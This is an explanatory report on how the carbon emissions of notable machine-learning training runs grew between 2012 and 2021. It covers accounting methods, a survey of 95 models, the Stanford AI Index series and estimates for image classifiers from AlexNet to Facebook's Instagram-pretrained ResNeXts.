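# How the carbon emissions of notable machine-learning training runs grew from 2012 to 2021, and what drove the growth

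## How a training run produces carbon emissions

Training a machine-learning model uses electricity, and power stations that burn coal, gas or oil to generate it emit greenhouse gases. Across the 95 models surveyed in *Counting Carbon* (Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia, 2023), emissions per model rose about a hundredfold between 2012 and 2021. Among only the largest landmark runs, they rose about a hundred-thousandfold. Estimates of the growth, and of how much of it is due to new model designs, larger datasets or automated searches for better designs, depend on which emissions are counted. Two careful estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of two without either being wrong.

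### Training, parameters and accelerators

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. A model that recognises animals in photographs takes in the pixels as numbers, combines them with its parameters through a long series of multiplications and additions, and outputs a score for each animal. The parameters are usually random at first, so the scores are useless. During training, the computer passes a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates how to adjust each parameter slightly to reduce the error, makes those changes, then repeats these steps with the next batch. A training run is one complete execution of this process.

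Using a finished model, called inference, also takes electricity. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), a study by researchers at Google and Berkeley, reports that most companies use more energy for inference than for training. But the study focuses on training because the energy used for training is easier to isolate.

Much of the arithmetic can happen in parallel, so researchers run it on accelerators, chips that carry out many operations at once. The common kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first built for computer graphics, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designed for neural networks. When several chips share a run, its energy use depends on accelerator-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. Sixteen GPUs running for 24 hours and eight GPUs running for 48 hours both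 come to 384 GPU-hours.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, is the usual measure of a run's size. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) warn against inferring energy use directly from training compute. Fetching data from a chip's main memory takes about 6,000 times the energy of one low-precision operation (1,300 picojoules against 0.21), and a model that does more arithmetic but fetches less can finish sooner. The paper cites an automated search that found faster models using 2.4 times as many FLOP.

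### The formula

The standard calculation has two steps:

Energy (kWh) = accelerators × hours × average power per accelerator (W) × PUE ÷ 1,000

Emissions (kg CO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg CO2e per kWh)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.5 means that cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 50% to the energy the equipment uses. The US average in 2020 was 1.59, while Google's data centre in Iowa had a PUE of 1.11.

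Carbon intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas that a grid emits for each kilowatt-hour it supplies. Emissions of different gases are converted to carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) according to how much they warm the planet. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia, for example, count a gram of methane as 28 grams of CO2e, based on its warming effect over a century. Carbon intensity varies far more than PUE or chip power, but less than accelerator-hours, which ranged from about 0.25 to more than 400,000 in Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia's survey. *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning* (Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) lists 20 g per kWh for servers in Quebec and 736.6 g for servers in Iowa, a 37-fold difference within North America.

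Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia give the example of a GPU that draws 300 W for 100 hours, which uses 0.3 kW × 100 h = 30 kWh. On a grid that emits 500 g of CO2e per kWh, the job emits 15 kg. On a grid that emits 100 g per kWh, the same job emits 3 kg.

The example, like the rest of the survey, leaves out PUE because the data were lacking. At the average PUE of American data centres in 2020, the GPU's 30 kWh would have become 47.7 kWh, and the 15 kg of emissions almost 24 kg. At a PUE of 1.11, emissions would have been about 16.7 kg. Because the formula multiplies its terms, a 50% error in any one of them produces a 50% error in the result.

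### Gross and net emissions

Many operators of large data centres buy clean energy. Their gross emissions are the total before deducting these purchases, and their net emissions are the total after. For Google's Iowa site in December 2020, Patterson and colleagues put gross emissions from the local grid at 478 g per kWh, and net emissions at 80 g after deducting the wind power that Google had bought. The 300 W GPU would have emitted about 16 kg gross there and under 3 kg net.

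A run's reported emissions depend on whether clean-energy purchases are subtracted and how strictly. The 80 g figure includes only clean energy that Google bought on the same local grid for the same hour, so a surplus at night could not offset a shortfall at noon. Under the conventional annual method, a company can offset a megawatt-hour used in Georgia in July with a certificate for a megawatt-hour of clean power from Montana in November. Google has bought enough renewable energy to match its annual consumption since 2017, so a run in Iowa has no net emissions by this method. The same job can therefore defensibly be reported as emitting 16 kg with no subtraction, 3 kg with hourly matching, or zero with annual matching.

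In their 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues call their figures "gross" because they leave out Google's annual matching, but those figures already reflect the hour-by-hour deduction. A "gross" figure from 2022 therefore corresponds to a "net" figure from 2021, and comparing the two papers' "gross" figures shows a fall in emissions that is partly due to the change of label.

Companies that follow the GHG Protocol, the main set of accounting rules for corporate emissions, report emissions from their electricity use by two methods. The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid, and the market-based method accounts for the company's electricity purchases. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* proposed keeping both methods but requiring the market-based one to match purchases to consumption hour by hour, from sources that could deliver the power.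 The proposal met resistance, and Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported in July that the organisation would hold a second consultation later in the year and aimed to publish the new standard in 2027. Gross emissions are the safer measure for comparing training runs over a decade, since a company's energy contracts can lower net emissions without any change to the training run.

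### Making the hardware, and keeping it switched on

The emissions described so far are operational, meaning they come from running the machines. Factories also emit greenhouse gases when they make the chips, servers and cooling equipment. Analysts call these embodied emissions and usually spread them over the hardware's working life, so each hour of use is assigned a small share.

In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) estimated BLOOM's share of the emissions from making the hardware it was trained on. An international group of researchers trained the model on the French supercomputer Jean Zay in 2022. The estimate assumed that making a server emits about 2,500 kg of CO2e and making a GPU emits at least 150 kg. Spread over a six-year life at 85% usage, these emissions came to 56 g per hour of server time and about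 3 g per hour of GPU time. Training BLOOM took 1.08 million GPU-hours, so its share of the manufacturing emissions was 11.2 t (metric tons).

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* attributes 24.7 t of CO2-equivalent emissions to the electricity used by the GPUs during training. The power the cluster drew with its network, storage and cooling on but its servers idle added 14.6 t, and manufacturing the equipment added 11.2 t. The total was 50.5 t, roughly double what the usual GPU-only calculation gives. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to that of its computing equipment, would have captured only part of the 14.6 t, because it counts idle servers as computing equipment.

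How much it matters to count manufacturing emissions depends on the grid. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) covers a newer part of the same supercomputer. Manufacturing, with small amounts for leaking refrigerant and emergency diesel, made up 46% of the yearly footprint there, because French electricity is very clean, at 21.7 g per kWh in the paper's data. If the same machines ran on the American average of 429 g, their electricity would emit about 4,400 t a year instead of 223.5 t, and that share would drop to about 4%. Patterson and colleagues count only emissions from operation, as do Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia. Leaving out manufacturing probably makes little difference for most of the runs in the survey, which used grids heavy in coal and gas.

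A larger omission is the work before the final run, when researchers train smaller versions, compare designs and restart after failures. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, put the final run at about 37% of the project's computing emissions, with intermediate runs and evaluation making up the rest. Published figures for earlier models seldom include any of this, so they cover the emissions from one run rather than from the model's whole development.

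### Where the inputs go wrong

People who estimate emissions after the fact rarely have a power reading. They usually use the chip's thermal design power (TDP) instead, its rated maximum draw, which anyone can look up. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia used TDP for all 95 models in their study.

A chip's TDP can be higher or lower than the power measured during training. The TPU v3 has a TDP of 450 W, but Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 283 W across four large Google models, with individual runs ranging from 245 W to 310 W. Those figures include memory, fans, network interface and the host computer's processor. Nvidia's V100, the most common GPU in the survey, has a TDP of 300 W and averaged 325 W with its surrounding system. An estimate from TDP would therefore overstate the energy of the average TPU v3 run by 59% and understate that of the V100 by about 8%. The researchers attribute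 the difference to features that let a GPU adjust its speed and voltage as it works and so run close to its limit. TPUs of that generation lacked these features, and their TDP described a worst case that training did not approach.

The same problem can reverse a comparison between chips. Going by specifications, the V100 does 1.5 times as much arithmetic per watt as the TPU v3, but in the measured runs the TPU v3 did twice as much per watt, partly because the V100 reached only about a fifth of its peak speed.

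BLOOM's accounts contain a milder case. The 24.7 t figure came from multiplying GPU-hours by the GPU's rated power (TDP) of 400 W, which implies a steady draw of about 153 kW. When the researchers metered the cluster, training added only 109 kW to its idle load, and the whole system drew 200 kW. At 200 kW for the 118 days of the run, electricity would account for about 32 t instead of 39 t. The higher figure probably counts some power twice, since a GPU's rated power already includes the chip's idle draw.

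Online calculators supply these assumptions for users who don't look them up themselves. In the ML Emissions Calculator, built by Lacoste and colleagues, users enter the type of chip, the hours and the location of the server. Green Algorithms works similarly. In April 2021 Patterson and colleagues tested both on models for which they had better information. The ML Emissions Calculator gave between 0.53 and 1.64 times their gross figures, and Green Algorithms between 0.91 and 2.42 times. On average (the geometric mean), the first was 8% low and the second 48% high. Patterson and colleagues' own figures were partly estimated. For GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, they had power readings from OpenAI but used the US grid average for carbon intensity.

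Errors of this size cannot account for a hundredfold rise, but they can easily reverse the order of two models whose emissions are within a factor of two of each other, as is the case for many neighbouring models.

Software that reads a chip's power sensors during the run does somewhat better, though it doesn't measure every part of the machine. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) compared several such tools with a wattmeter. CodeCarbon reported between 80% and 102% of the metered energy, and CarbonTracker between 64% and 85%. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) used an energy meter to measure a workstation's consumption while it ran 50 trained models. The ML Emissions Calculator and CodeCarbon were both off by up to 40%. The calculator's fixed 300 W was too high for small models and far too low for the largest, which drew 534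 W at the socket. Fischer tested inference, so these percentages may not apply to training.

A wrong assumption about location can distort an emissions estimate more than a wrong assumption about power. The calculator's original table gives 736.6 g per kWh for Microsoft's servers in Des Moines and 566.3 g for Google's in Council Bluffs, both in Iowa, where Patterson and colleagues later used 478 g. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's language models, quotes 27 t for BLOOM on a grid of 57 g per kWh, then applies the American average of 385 g to every model to compare them as if they shared a data centre. This raises BLOOM's figure to roughly 180 t, which is useful for comparing efficiency but does not represent its actual emissions. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) gives 220 t for the same model, against published figures of 50 to 80 t, because of its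 assumptions about the training location and electricity mix.

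## A hundredfold or a hundred-thousandfold: two measures of the rise

Both growth figures come from much the same calculation and differ mainly in which models they include. The hundredfold rise is an average over research papers whose models competed on standard benchmarks. The hundred-thousandfold rise comes from six famous models, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2021.

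### The survey of 95 models

Machine-learning papers often leave out how long training took and where it happened, so Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia asked the researchers. They drew an even sample of 500 papers published between 2012 and 2021 from a dataset that Neil Thompson and colleagues had compiled to study machine learning's computing needs. They emailed each paper's first author to ask for the location of the computers, the type of hardware and the total training time. After several reminders, they had usable answers for 77 papers (15.4%), which covered 95 models because some papers included more than one.

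The models cover five tasks, each with its own benchmark:

| Task | What the model does | Benchmark | Models | Publication years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Names the main object in a photograph | ImageNet | 35 | 2012–2021 |
| Machine translation | Translates English into French or German | WMT 2014 | 30 | 2016–2021 |
| Named entity recognition | Finds names of people, places and organisations in text | CoNLL 2003 | 11 | 2015–2021 |
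| Question answering | Finds the answer to a question in a passage | SQuAD 1.1 | 10 | 2016–2021 |
| Object detection | Locates each object in a photograph | MS COCO | 9 | 2019–2021 |

All of the models were new designs when they appeared. On average they scored within 8% of the best result at the time, but most did not set records.

Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia estimated emissions from TDP, without PUE, using each grid's average carbon intensity for the year of training. American grid figures were available by state or smaller area, while China had a single national figure. The researchers used companies' published figures for company data centres and commercial clouds. They did not subtract offsets or clean-energy contracts, but some of the company figures accounted for local renewable energy, so a few estimates may be closer to net emissions than to gross.

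### What the survey found

Average emissions per model rose about 100-fold over the period, doubling roughly every 16 months, but the pattern was less regular within individual tasks. Emissions showed no consistent rise in image classification or question answering, and in machine translation they peaked in 2019 and then fell. The clearest change was that a few very large runs appeared in image classification and question answering between 2019 and 2021, each emitting roughly 10 to 100 t.

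A few runs like these can dominate an average. The 95 models in the sample emitted about 253 t in total, or 2.7 t per model, and a single run of 100 t would make up about 40% of that total. The median training time was only 72 accelerator-hours. On a 300 W chip, at the sample's average grid carbon intensity of 372 g per kWh, a run of that length emits about 8 kg. The mean is more than 300 times that.

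Training time accounts for most of the spread, since the longest run used over a million times as many accelerator-hours as the shortest. Chip power varied far less. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia give a range of 180 W to 300 W, although nine of their models used the TPU v3, which their appendix lists at 450 W. Even with the TPU included, the highest-power chip in the appendix draws only 2.5 times as much as the lowest. Chip power could therefore explain only a small part of a hundredfold rise.

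The grids differed more than the chips did. Models trained on mainly hydroelectric grids averaged 100.6 g per kWh, and those on mainly coal-fired grids averaged 512.3 g, a fivefold gap. The gap between individual models can be much wider, because the grid in one Canadian province emits as little as 1.3 g per kWh. Some hydro-powered runs emitted about a hundredth as much as coal-powered runs that used similar amounts of energy. Even on the cleanest grid in the sample, the longest run would have emitted more than a ton, about a thirtieth of its actual emissions.

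The average carbon intensity of the grids that powered this training did not fall over the decade, and the number of models that relied mainly on coal power rose sharply. Half of the models (48) were trained in the United States and another 18 in China. Both countries generated much of their electricity from fossil fuels.

The survey's text counts 34 models on low-carbon grids and describes them as less than a quarter of the sample, but 34 out of 95 is more than a third. The survey's table of energy sources lists only 22 such models, 19 on mainly hydroelectric grids and three on mainly nuclear ones. The other 12 of the 34 ran mainly on oil. Fossil fuels were therefore the main source for 73 of the 95 models, not the 61 given in the text. The error does not affect the emissions estimates, which use each grid's own carbon intensity.

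Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia also checked whether higher emissions went with better results. ImageNet was the only dataset on which accuracy rose systematically with emissions, and the relationship was loose. The two most accurate of the 35 classifiers were also the two largest emitters, but the third-largest emitter reached 76% accuracy, near the lower end, and some low emitters were very accurate. Among the smallest runs, slightly higher emissions went with much higher accuracy.

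In translation, there was no clear link between emissions and BLEU, a standard score for how closely a machine's translation matches a human one. English–French models tended to emit more than English–German ones, perhaps because the French training set is almost four times as large. In question answering and named entity recognition, heavy and light emitters got similar scores, but 10 and 11 models are too few for firm conclusions. Object detection had too few models to compare.

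### How far to trust the hundredfold

The biggest problem with the average is that the mix of tasks changes over time. From 2012 to 2014 the sample contains only image classifiers. Named entity recognition enters in 2015, translation and question answering in 2016, and object detection in 2019. If the added tasks need longer training than image classification, the average rises even when emissions don't rise for any single task.

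If every image classifier emitted 20 kg and every translation model 1,000 kg, every year, a sample of only classifiers would average 20 kg, and a sample with equal numbers of each would average 510 kg. Adding translation models would therefore raise the average about 25-fold, even with no growth in either task's emissions. The year a task first appears in the sample also doesn't show when researchers took it up. The MS COCO benchmark dates from 2014, for example, but the sample's first object detector is from 2019.

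Image classification is the only task that spans the whole period, and its training emissions show no consistent rise. This is a reason to doubt that the hundredfold figure describes the growth of any particular kind of model, even if emissions from training the largest classifiers did grow a lot.

The survey's other averages are consistent with this. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia write that average emissions per model rose from 487 tons in 2015–2016 to 2,020 tons in "2020-2022". These figures must be in kilograms, since 487 tons for one model would exceed the 253-ton total for the whole sample. The second period must also end in 2021, when the sample does. Average emissions therefore rose only fourfold over about five years, doubling roughly every two and a half years.

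A fourfold rise after 2015–2016 fits within a hundredfold rise since 2012 only if emissions grew very fast at the start. Dividing 2,020 kg by 100 gives an average of about 20 kg in 2012. Emissions would then have risen about 24-fold by 2015–2016, when the first text models joined the image classifiers. This estimate is rough because the hundredfold figure comes from a chart that uses trimmed means, which are averages that drop extreme values, while the kilogram figures may be plain averages.

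The corrected figures also suggest that the rise was not steady. The average over all years was about 2,660 kg, higher than the average for either 2015–2016 or 2020–2021. The models of 2017 to 2019 must therefore have emitted the most on average, unless the image classifiers of 2012 to 2014 emitted unexpectedly large amounts. This fits the 2019 peak in translation emissions.

The low response rate adds uncertainty that is harder to correct. Details are missing for 423 papers, and nobody knows how their training runs compared with those of the 77 papers with data. If company researchers with very large runs were less free to answer, the survey understates the growth. If researchers had lost the records for older papers, the early averages rest on a small, unrepresentative set of runs. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia acknowledge that the sample does not fully represent the field.

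David Mytton, who writes about the sustainability of computing, points out in *Influencing the carbon emissions of AI* that a grid's mix of power sources changes from hour to hour, so a yearly average cannot give accurate emissions for a job that lasts hours or days. Most runs in the survey were that short. This is a fair criticism of any single estimate, but the errors are unlikely to have produced much of the upward trend, because some runs will have used cleaner power than average and others dirtier. Leaving out PUE lowers every estimate by a modest factor and cannot explain a large rise either.

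### The AI Index series

The steeper figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical review of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. One of its charts gives estimated training emissions for selected models. These are the six up to 2021:

| Year | Model | Type | Emissions (tons CO2e) | Multiple of the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
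| 2012 | AlexNet | Image classifier | 0.01 | – |
| 2014 | VGG16 | Image classifier | 0.31 | 31 |
| 2018 | BERT-Large | Language model | 2.60 | 8.4 |
| 2019 | RoBERTa Large | Language model | 5.50 | 2.1 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Language model | 588 | 107 |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Language model | 1,432 | 2.4 |

From AlexNet to Megatron-Turing NLG, emissions rose about 143,000-fold in nine years, doubling roughly every six months. The ratio is imprecise because AlexNet's figure of 0.01 is rounded. The true value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, which would put the ratio between about 95,000 and 286,000 even if every other number were exact. The doubling time hardly changes across that range. Starting from VGG16 instead gives a rise of about 4,600-fold in seven years, or a doubling every seven months.

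The choice of end year matters more. Emissions rose 550-fold between 2012 and 2019, doubling about every nine months, then another 260-fold in the next two years. The step from RoBERTa to GPT-3 accounted for nearly all of that later rise and was slightly larger than the survey's entire rise over nine years.

Stanford HAI estimated emissions with the calculator that Lacoste and colleagues published in 2019. Its method is much like the survey's, which is unsurprising because Luccioni co-wrote both the survey and the calculator. The Stanford team took the number of chips and the length of the run from each model's paper or from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. They inferred the cloud provider from known partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft Azure, and the location of the computers from where the developers worked.

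The location is the weakest of these inputs. In the calculator's data, Azure's servers in San Francisco have a third of the carbon intensity of those in Des Moines, so entering the wrong city would change a run's estimated emissions threefold. The data are also ageing, as Lacoste, Luccioni and Schmidt no longer actively update them or the code, according to the calculator's repository, *Machine Learning's CO2 Impact*. The survey, by contrast, used the average carbon intensity for the year of each run.

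It is also unclear how many of the six figures came from the calculator. Stanford HAI's *2025 AI Index report* (2025) gives the same numbers for these models, but describes a mixture of figures that developers had published and calculator estimates to fill the gaps. Stanford HAI compared the calculator's results with developers' figures and found them largely consistent. Mixed sources are still common in this field. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of research on AI's environmental footprint, concludes that studies differ so much in scope, metrics and methods that they are difficult to compare.

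Even if such errors made the 143,000-fold rise too high by a factor of ten, emissions would still have doubled about every eight months.

Data on computing power provide a rough check on the emissions series. Epoch AI, cited by Stanford HAI, estimates that the training compute of notable models doubles about every five months, while the energy efficiency of machine-learning chips improves by about 40% a year. At those rates, compute grows about 5.3-fold a year. Dividing by 1.4 for better chips gives growth in energy use of about 3.8-fold a year, or a doubling about every six months, which is very close to the rate in the emissions series. The agreement is partly luck, since the estimates cover different periods and sets of models, but it suggests that the series is roughly right.

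The chart also includes everyday comparisons, which need correcting. It gives 0.99 tons for one passenger flying between New York and San Francisco, and 63 tons for a car over its lifetime, including fuel. The chart cites a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues, whose best-known estimate, 626,155 lb of CO2e, is often described as the lifetime emissions of five cars. One car is then about 125,000 lb, which is 63 American short tons of 2,000 lb, or 57 t. The flight is probably in short tons too, which makes it about 0.9 t. The models' emissions are probably in metric tons, because the calculations used kilograms. If so, Megatron-Turing NLG emitted as much as 25 cars rather than 23.

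### Typical papers and landmark runs

The two measures are close in 2012. The survey's figures imply an average of about 20 kg per model, and the AI Index gives about 10 kg for AlexNet. AlexNet came from a research paper and competed on ImageNet, so it was the kind of work the survey sampled. By 2021 the measures were far apart. The survey's average for its last years was about 2 t, while training Megatron-Turing NLG emitted 1,432 t, about 700 times as much and nearly six times the total for all 95 models in the survey.

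The gap arose because most researchers did not scale up their training runs as fast as the largest companies did. In 2021, a team could still publish a better translation model after training on a few chips for a few days. The survey's choice of tasks also largely excluded general-purpose language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI did not build for any one benchmark. The longest run in the survey used about 400,000 accelerator-hours, compared with an estimated 3.5 million for GPT-3. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia suggest that Transformers, larger datasets and architecture search explain the largest runs in their survey, though they did not try to separate the effects.

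The survey's average is therefore the better guide to what an ordinary published model emitted, though its mix of tasks changed over time. The AI Index series is more useful for the largest runs, but it isn't strictly a list of records. Stanford HAI chose 52 models for their influence, and the chart shows only some of them, with none from 2013 or from 2015 to 2017. Some of the survey's runs from 2019 to 2021 emitted far more than RoBERTa's 5.5 tons. If any of them date from 2019, that year's record was well above RoBERTa's emissions, and part of the 107-fold jump to GPT-3 comes from Stanford HAI's choice of models for the chart.

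## Image classifiers from AlexNet to the Vision Transformer

Image classification shows the growth in emissions more clearly than the average across Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia's survey, because the task appears throughout the survey and its goal stayed the same. Between 2012 and 2015, the winning error rate in the field's main competition fell by more than three-quarters, while the emissions of a single run rose from roughly 25 kg to at most about 300 kg. From 2018, a few companies began runs that emitted 10 to 20 t. These runs still used convolutional networks, as in 2012, and came before Transformers had influenced image classification.

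### ImageNet and convolutional networks

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs in about 21,000 categories. Most researchers use ImageNet-1K, a subset with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, which was the basis of a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017. Entrants competed on top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the model's five best guesses don't include the right answer. Most later papers quote top-1 accuracy, a stricter measure that counts only the best guess. *Deep Residual Learning* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), the slides of their competition talk, lists winning top-5 errors of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011, 16.4% in 2012 and 3.57% in 2015.

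A convolutional network scans an image with small filters. Each filter is a grid of parameters, perhaps three by three, which the network multiplies with the pixels at one position after another to map where a pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, so early layers tend to detect edges and colours and later ones detect wheels or faces. Using the same filter at every position keeps the number of parameters in these layers low, but the network still does a lot of arithmetic. The total for a training run is the arithmetic per image, times the number of images, times the number of epochs, or passes through the dataset.

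### AlexNet, 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. It had five convolutional layers followed by three layers that connect every input to every output. Removing any convolutional layer made the results worse, even though each held no more than 1% of the parameters. GPU memory and how long the researchers were willing to train it limited the network's size.

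Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX 580* gives a maximum draw of 244 W for the version with 1.5 GB of memory. AlexNet used the 3 GB version, which may have drawn a little more. With the average carbon intensity of Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia's sample, the calculation runs:

2 GPUs × 120 to 144 hours = 240 to 288 GPU-hours

240 to 288 GPU-hours × 244 W = 59 to 70 kWh

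59 to 70 kWh × 372 g per kWh = 22 to 26 kg CO2e

This estimate leaves out the rest of the computer and any cooling, and it doesn't account for Toronto's unusually clean electricity. The survey's Canadian grids range from 1.3 to 52.9 g per kWh by province, and at the top of that range AlexNet's run would have emitted only 3 to 4 kg. Ontario was still burning some coal in 2012, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

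Stanford HAI's published figure of 0.01 t, or 10 kg, lies between the two results above, 3.4 kg and 24 kg. Allowing for rounding, two GPUs would produce that figure on a grid emitting between 70 and 260 g per kWh. One GPU at 372 g per kWh would emit 11 to 13 kg, which also rounds to 0.01 t. Starting the AI Index series from 24 kg would reduce its rise to about 60,000-fold, and starting from 3.4 kg would increase it to about 420,000-fold, but the doubling time would stay at roughly six to seven months.

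### VGG and ResNet, 2014 and 2015

The VGG networks, named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, kept AlexNet's general plan and made it deeper. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used three-by-three filters throughout and tried networks of 11 to 19 layers. Three such layers in a row cover a seven-by-seven patch of the picture, the same as one layer of seven-by-seven filters. If each layer takes in and puts out C channels (feature maps), the stack needs 3 × 9 × C² = 27C² parameters and the single layer needs 49C². Small filters therefore let the networks grow deeper with fewer added parameters, though every extra layer still added arithmetic.

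Training each VGG network took two to three weeks on four Nvidia Titan Black GPUs, or 1,344 to 2,016 GPU-hours. At 250 W per GPU, the usual rating for Nvidia's top cards of the time, this used 336 to 504 kWh, which corresponds to emissions of 125 to 187 kg at 372 g per kWh. Stanford HAI's figure is 310 kg. A three-week run in a data centre with the average American PUE of 1.59 would emit 298 kg, so getting close to the published figure requires high values for every assumption, while AlexNet's 10 kg requires low ones. As a result, VGG's published emissions are 31 times AlexNet's, whereas the same assumptions for both give a factor of five to nine.

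*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, 2015) showed that adding layers to a network could increase its error. A plain 34-layer network had a higher top-1 error than a plain 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). Its error was also higher on the training images, so memorisation of the training set was not the cause. The researchers' remedy was the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output. If a block has nothing useful to contribute, training only has to push the block's own output towards zero. With these connections, the 34-layer network's error dropped to 25.03%, and the researchers could train a network with 152 layers.

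To limit training time, each block of the deeper ResNets shrinks its data before the compute-heavy three-by-three step and expands it again afterwards. ResNet-152 does 11.3 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) per image, against 15.3 billion for the 16-layer VGG and 19.6 billion for the 19-layer one. But ResNet-152 trained for longer, up to 600,000 steps of 256 images, or 120 epochs, where VGG took 74. Counting only forward passes, its training run took about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ multiply-adds, which falls between the totals for the two VGG networks (1.4 and 1.9 × 10¹⁸).

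The main text of the ResNet-152 paper gives no GPU count or hours for the ImageNet runs, so the emissions have to be estimated from related networks. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (2017) reports that 90 epochs of the smaller ResNet-50 took 14 days on one Nvidia M40, which at 250 W is 84 kWh. ResNet-152 does about three times the arithmetic per image and trained for a third more epochs, which implies about 330 kWh and 124 kg. A second estimate uses ResNet-200, a later and deeper version, which took about three weeks on eight GPUs according to *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016). Scaling down from that gives about 280 kg. The second estimate is more than twice the first, probably because chips seldom run at the same fraction of their peak speed in different set-ups. On either estimate, ResNet-152 emitted about as much as VGG.

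These figures are each for one network, but the competition entries averaged the predictions of several. AlexNet's 16.4% error came from five networks, VGG's 7.3% from seven and ResNet's 3.57% from six of different depths. Seven full-length VGG runs would have emitted about a ton, although Simonyan and Zisserman started some networks from others they had already trained, which probably saved time. After the competition they found that two well-chosen networks did better than the seven, with 6.8% error.

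### Did newer chips lower the cost of the same run?

Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K became so standard that it can be used to compare hardware. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, trained the model on one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, in three runs of ten epochs each, and measured 0.394 kWh per epoch. At that rate, 90 epochs would take 35.5 kWh. The estimate for the M40, a chip from 2015, is 84 kWh, about 2.4 times as much.

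The real gain could be smaller, because Wilson and colleagues measured energy with Carbontracker, which gave readings well below the wattmeter's in the 2023 comparison. Correcting for that would cut the gain to between 1.5 and 2 times, though the M40 figure also leaves out the energy used by the rest of its computer. Epoch AI's estimate that energy efficiency improves 40% a year implies a gain of about 4.5 times over the four and a half years between the chips. Part of the shortfall may come from the program, which was a standard example script. An A100 running at its full 400 W would take about an hour to use 0.394 kWh. At that rate it processes roughly 360 images a second, only about four times as many as the M40, and a program tuned to the chip would probably be much faster.

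Researchers also began to train for longer. Wilson and colleagues take 300 epochs as representative, following a 2021 recipe that improves the old network's accuracy. That comes to 118 kWh, 40% more than the 90-epoch run on the M40, so the longer training more than offset the energy saved by the newer chip.

To estimate the total emissions from training on ImageNet, they sampled papers from one large conference, estimated the share that trained on ImageNet from scratch, and applied that share to all publications mentioning the dataset. This gave about 46,000 runs between 2017 and 2025, which used 5.46 GWh of electricity and emitted about 2,430 t of CO2e at a world average of 445 g per kWh. They call this a strict lower bound because most runs never lead to a paper. That seems too confident, since the same number of runs would give only about 730 t if the typical paper used 90 epochs instead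 of 300. But the A100 did not exist for the first three years, and older chips would have used more electricity. Even the higher total is only 1.7 times Stanford HAI's estimate for the single training run of Megatron-Turing NLG.

### Hundreds of millions of photographs, 2018 to 2020

By 2018 the largest companies had far more photographs than ImageNet offered, but no one to label them. Dhruv Mahajan and colleagues at Facebook instead used the hashtags that people attach to their own Instagram pictures. These tags are unreliable (a picture tagged #dog may show a dog's owner), but they were free and plentiful. The team pre-trained convolutional networks to predict the hashtags of up to 3.5 billion pictures, then trained them further on ImageNet to learn its 1,000 categories.

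The networks were ResNeXts, a variant of ResNet. Training a mid-sized one took about 22 days on 336 GPUs, or 177,000 GPU-hours. Assuming 300 W per GPU and the same 372 g per kWh as before, the run used about 53,000 kWh and emitted about 20 t, more than a hundred times as much as VGG. Much of the increase came from the data, since a single pass through the 3.5 billion pictures processed 37 times as many images as VGG did in all 74 of its epochs. Facebook's best result, 85.4% top-1 accuracy, came from a larger network pre-trained on a subset of 940 million pictures with better-matched hashtags, so the 20 t estimate is not for the run that set the record.

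Twenty tons is more than seven times Stanford HAI's estimate for BERT-Large, the language model that represents 2018 in its series. At least some of that year's heaviest training was therefore in vision and used no Transformer.

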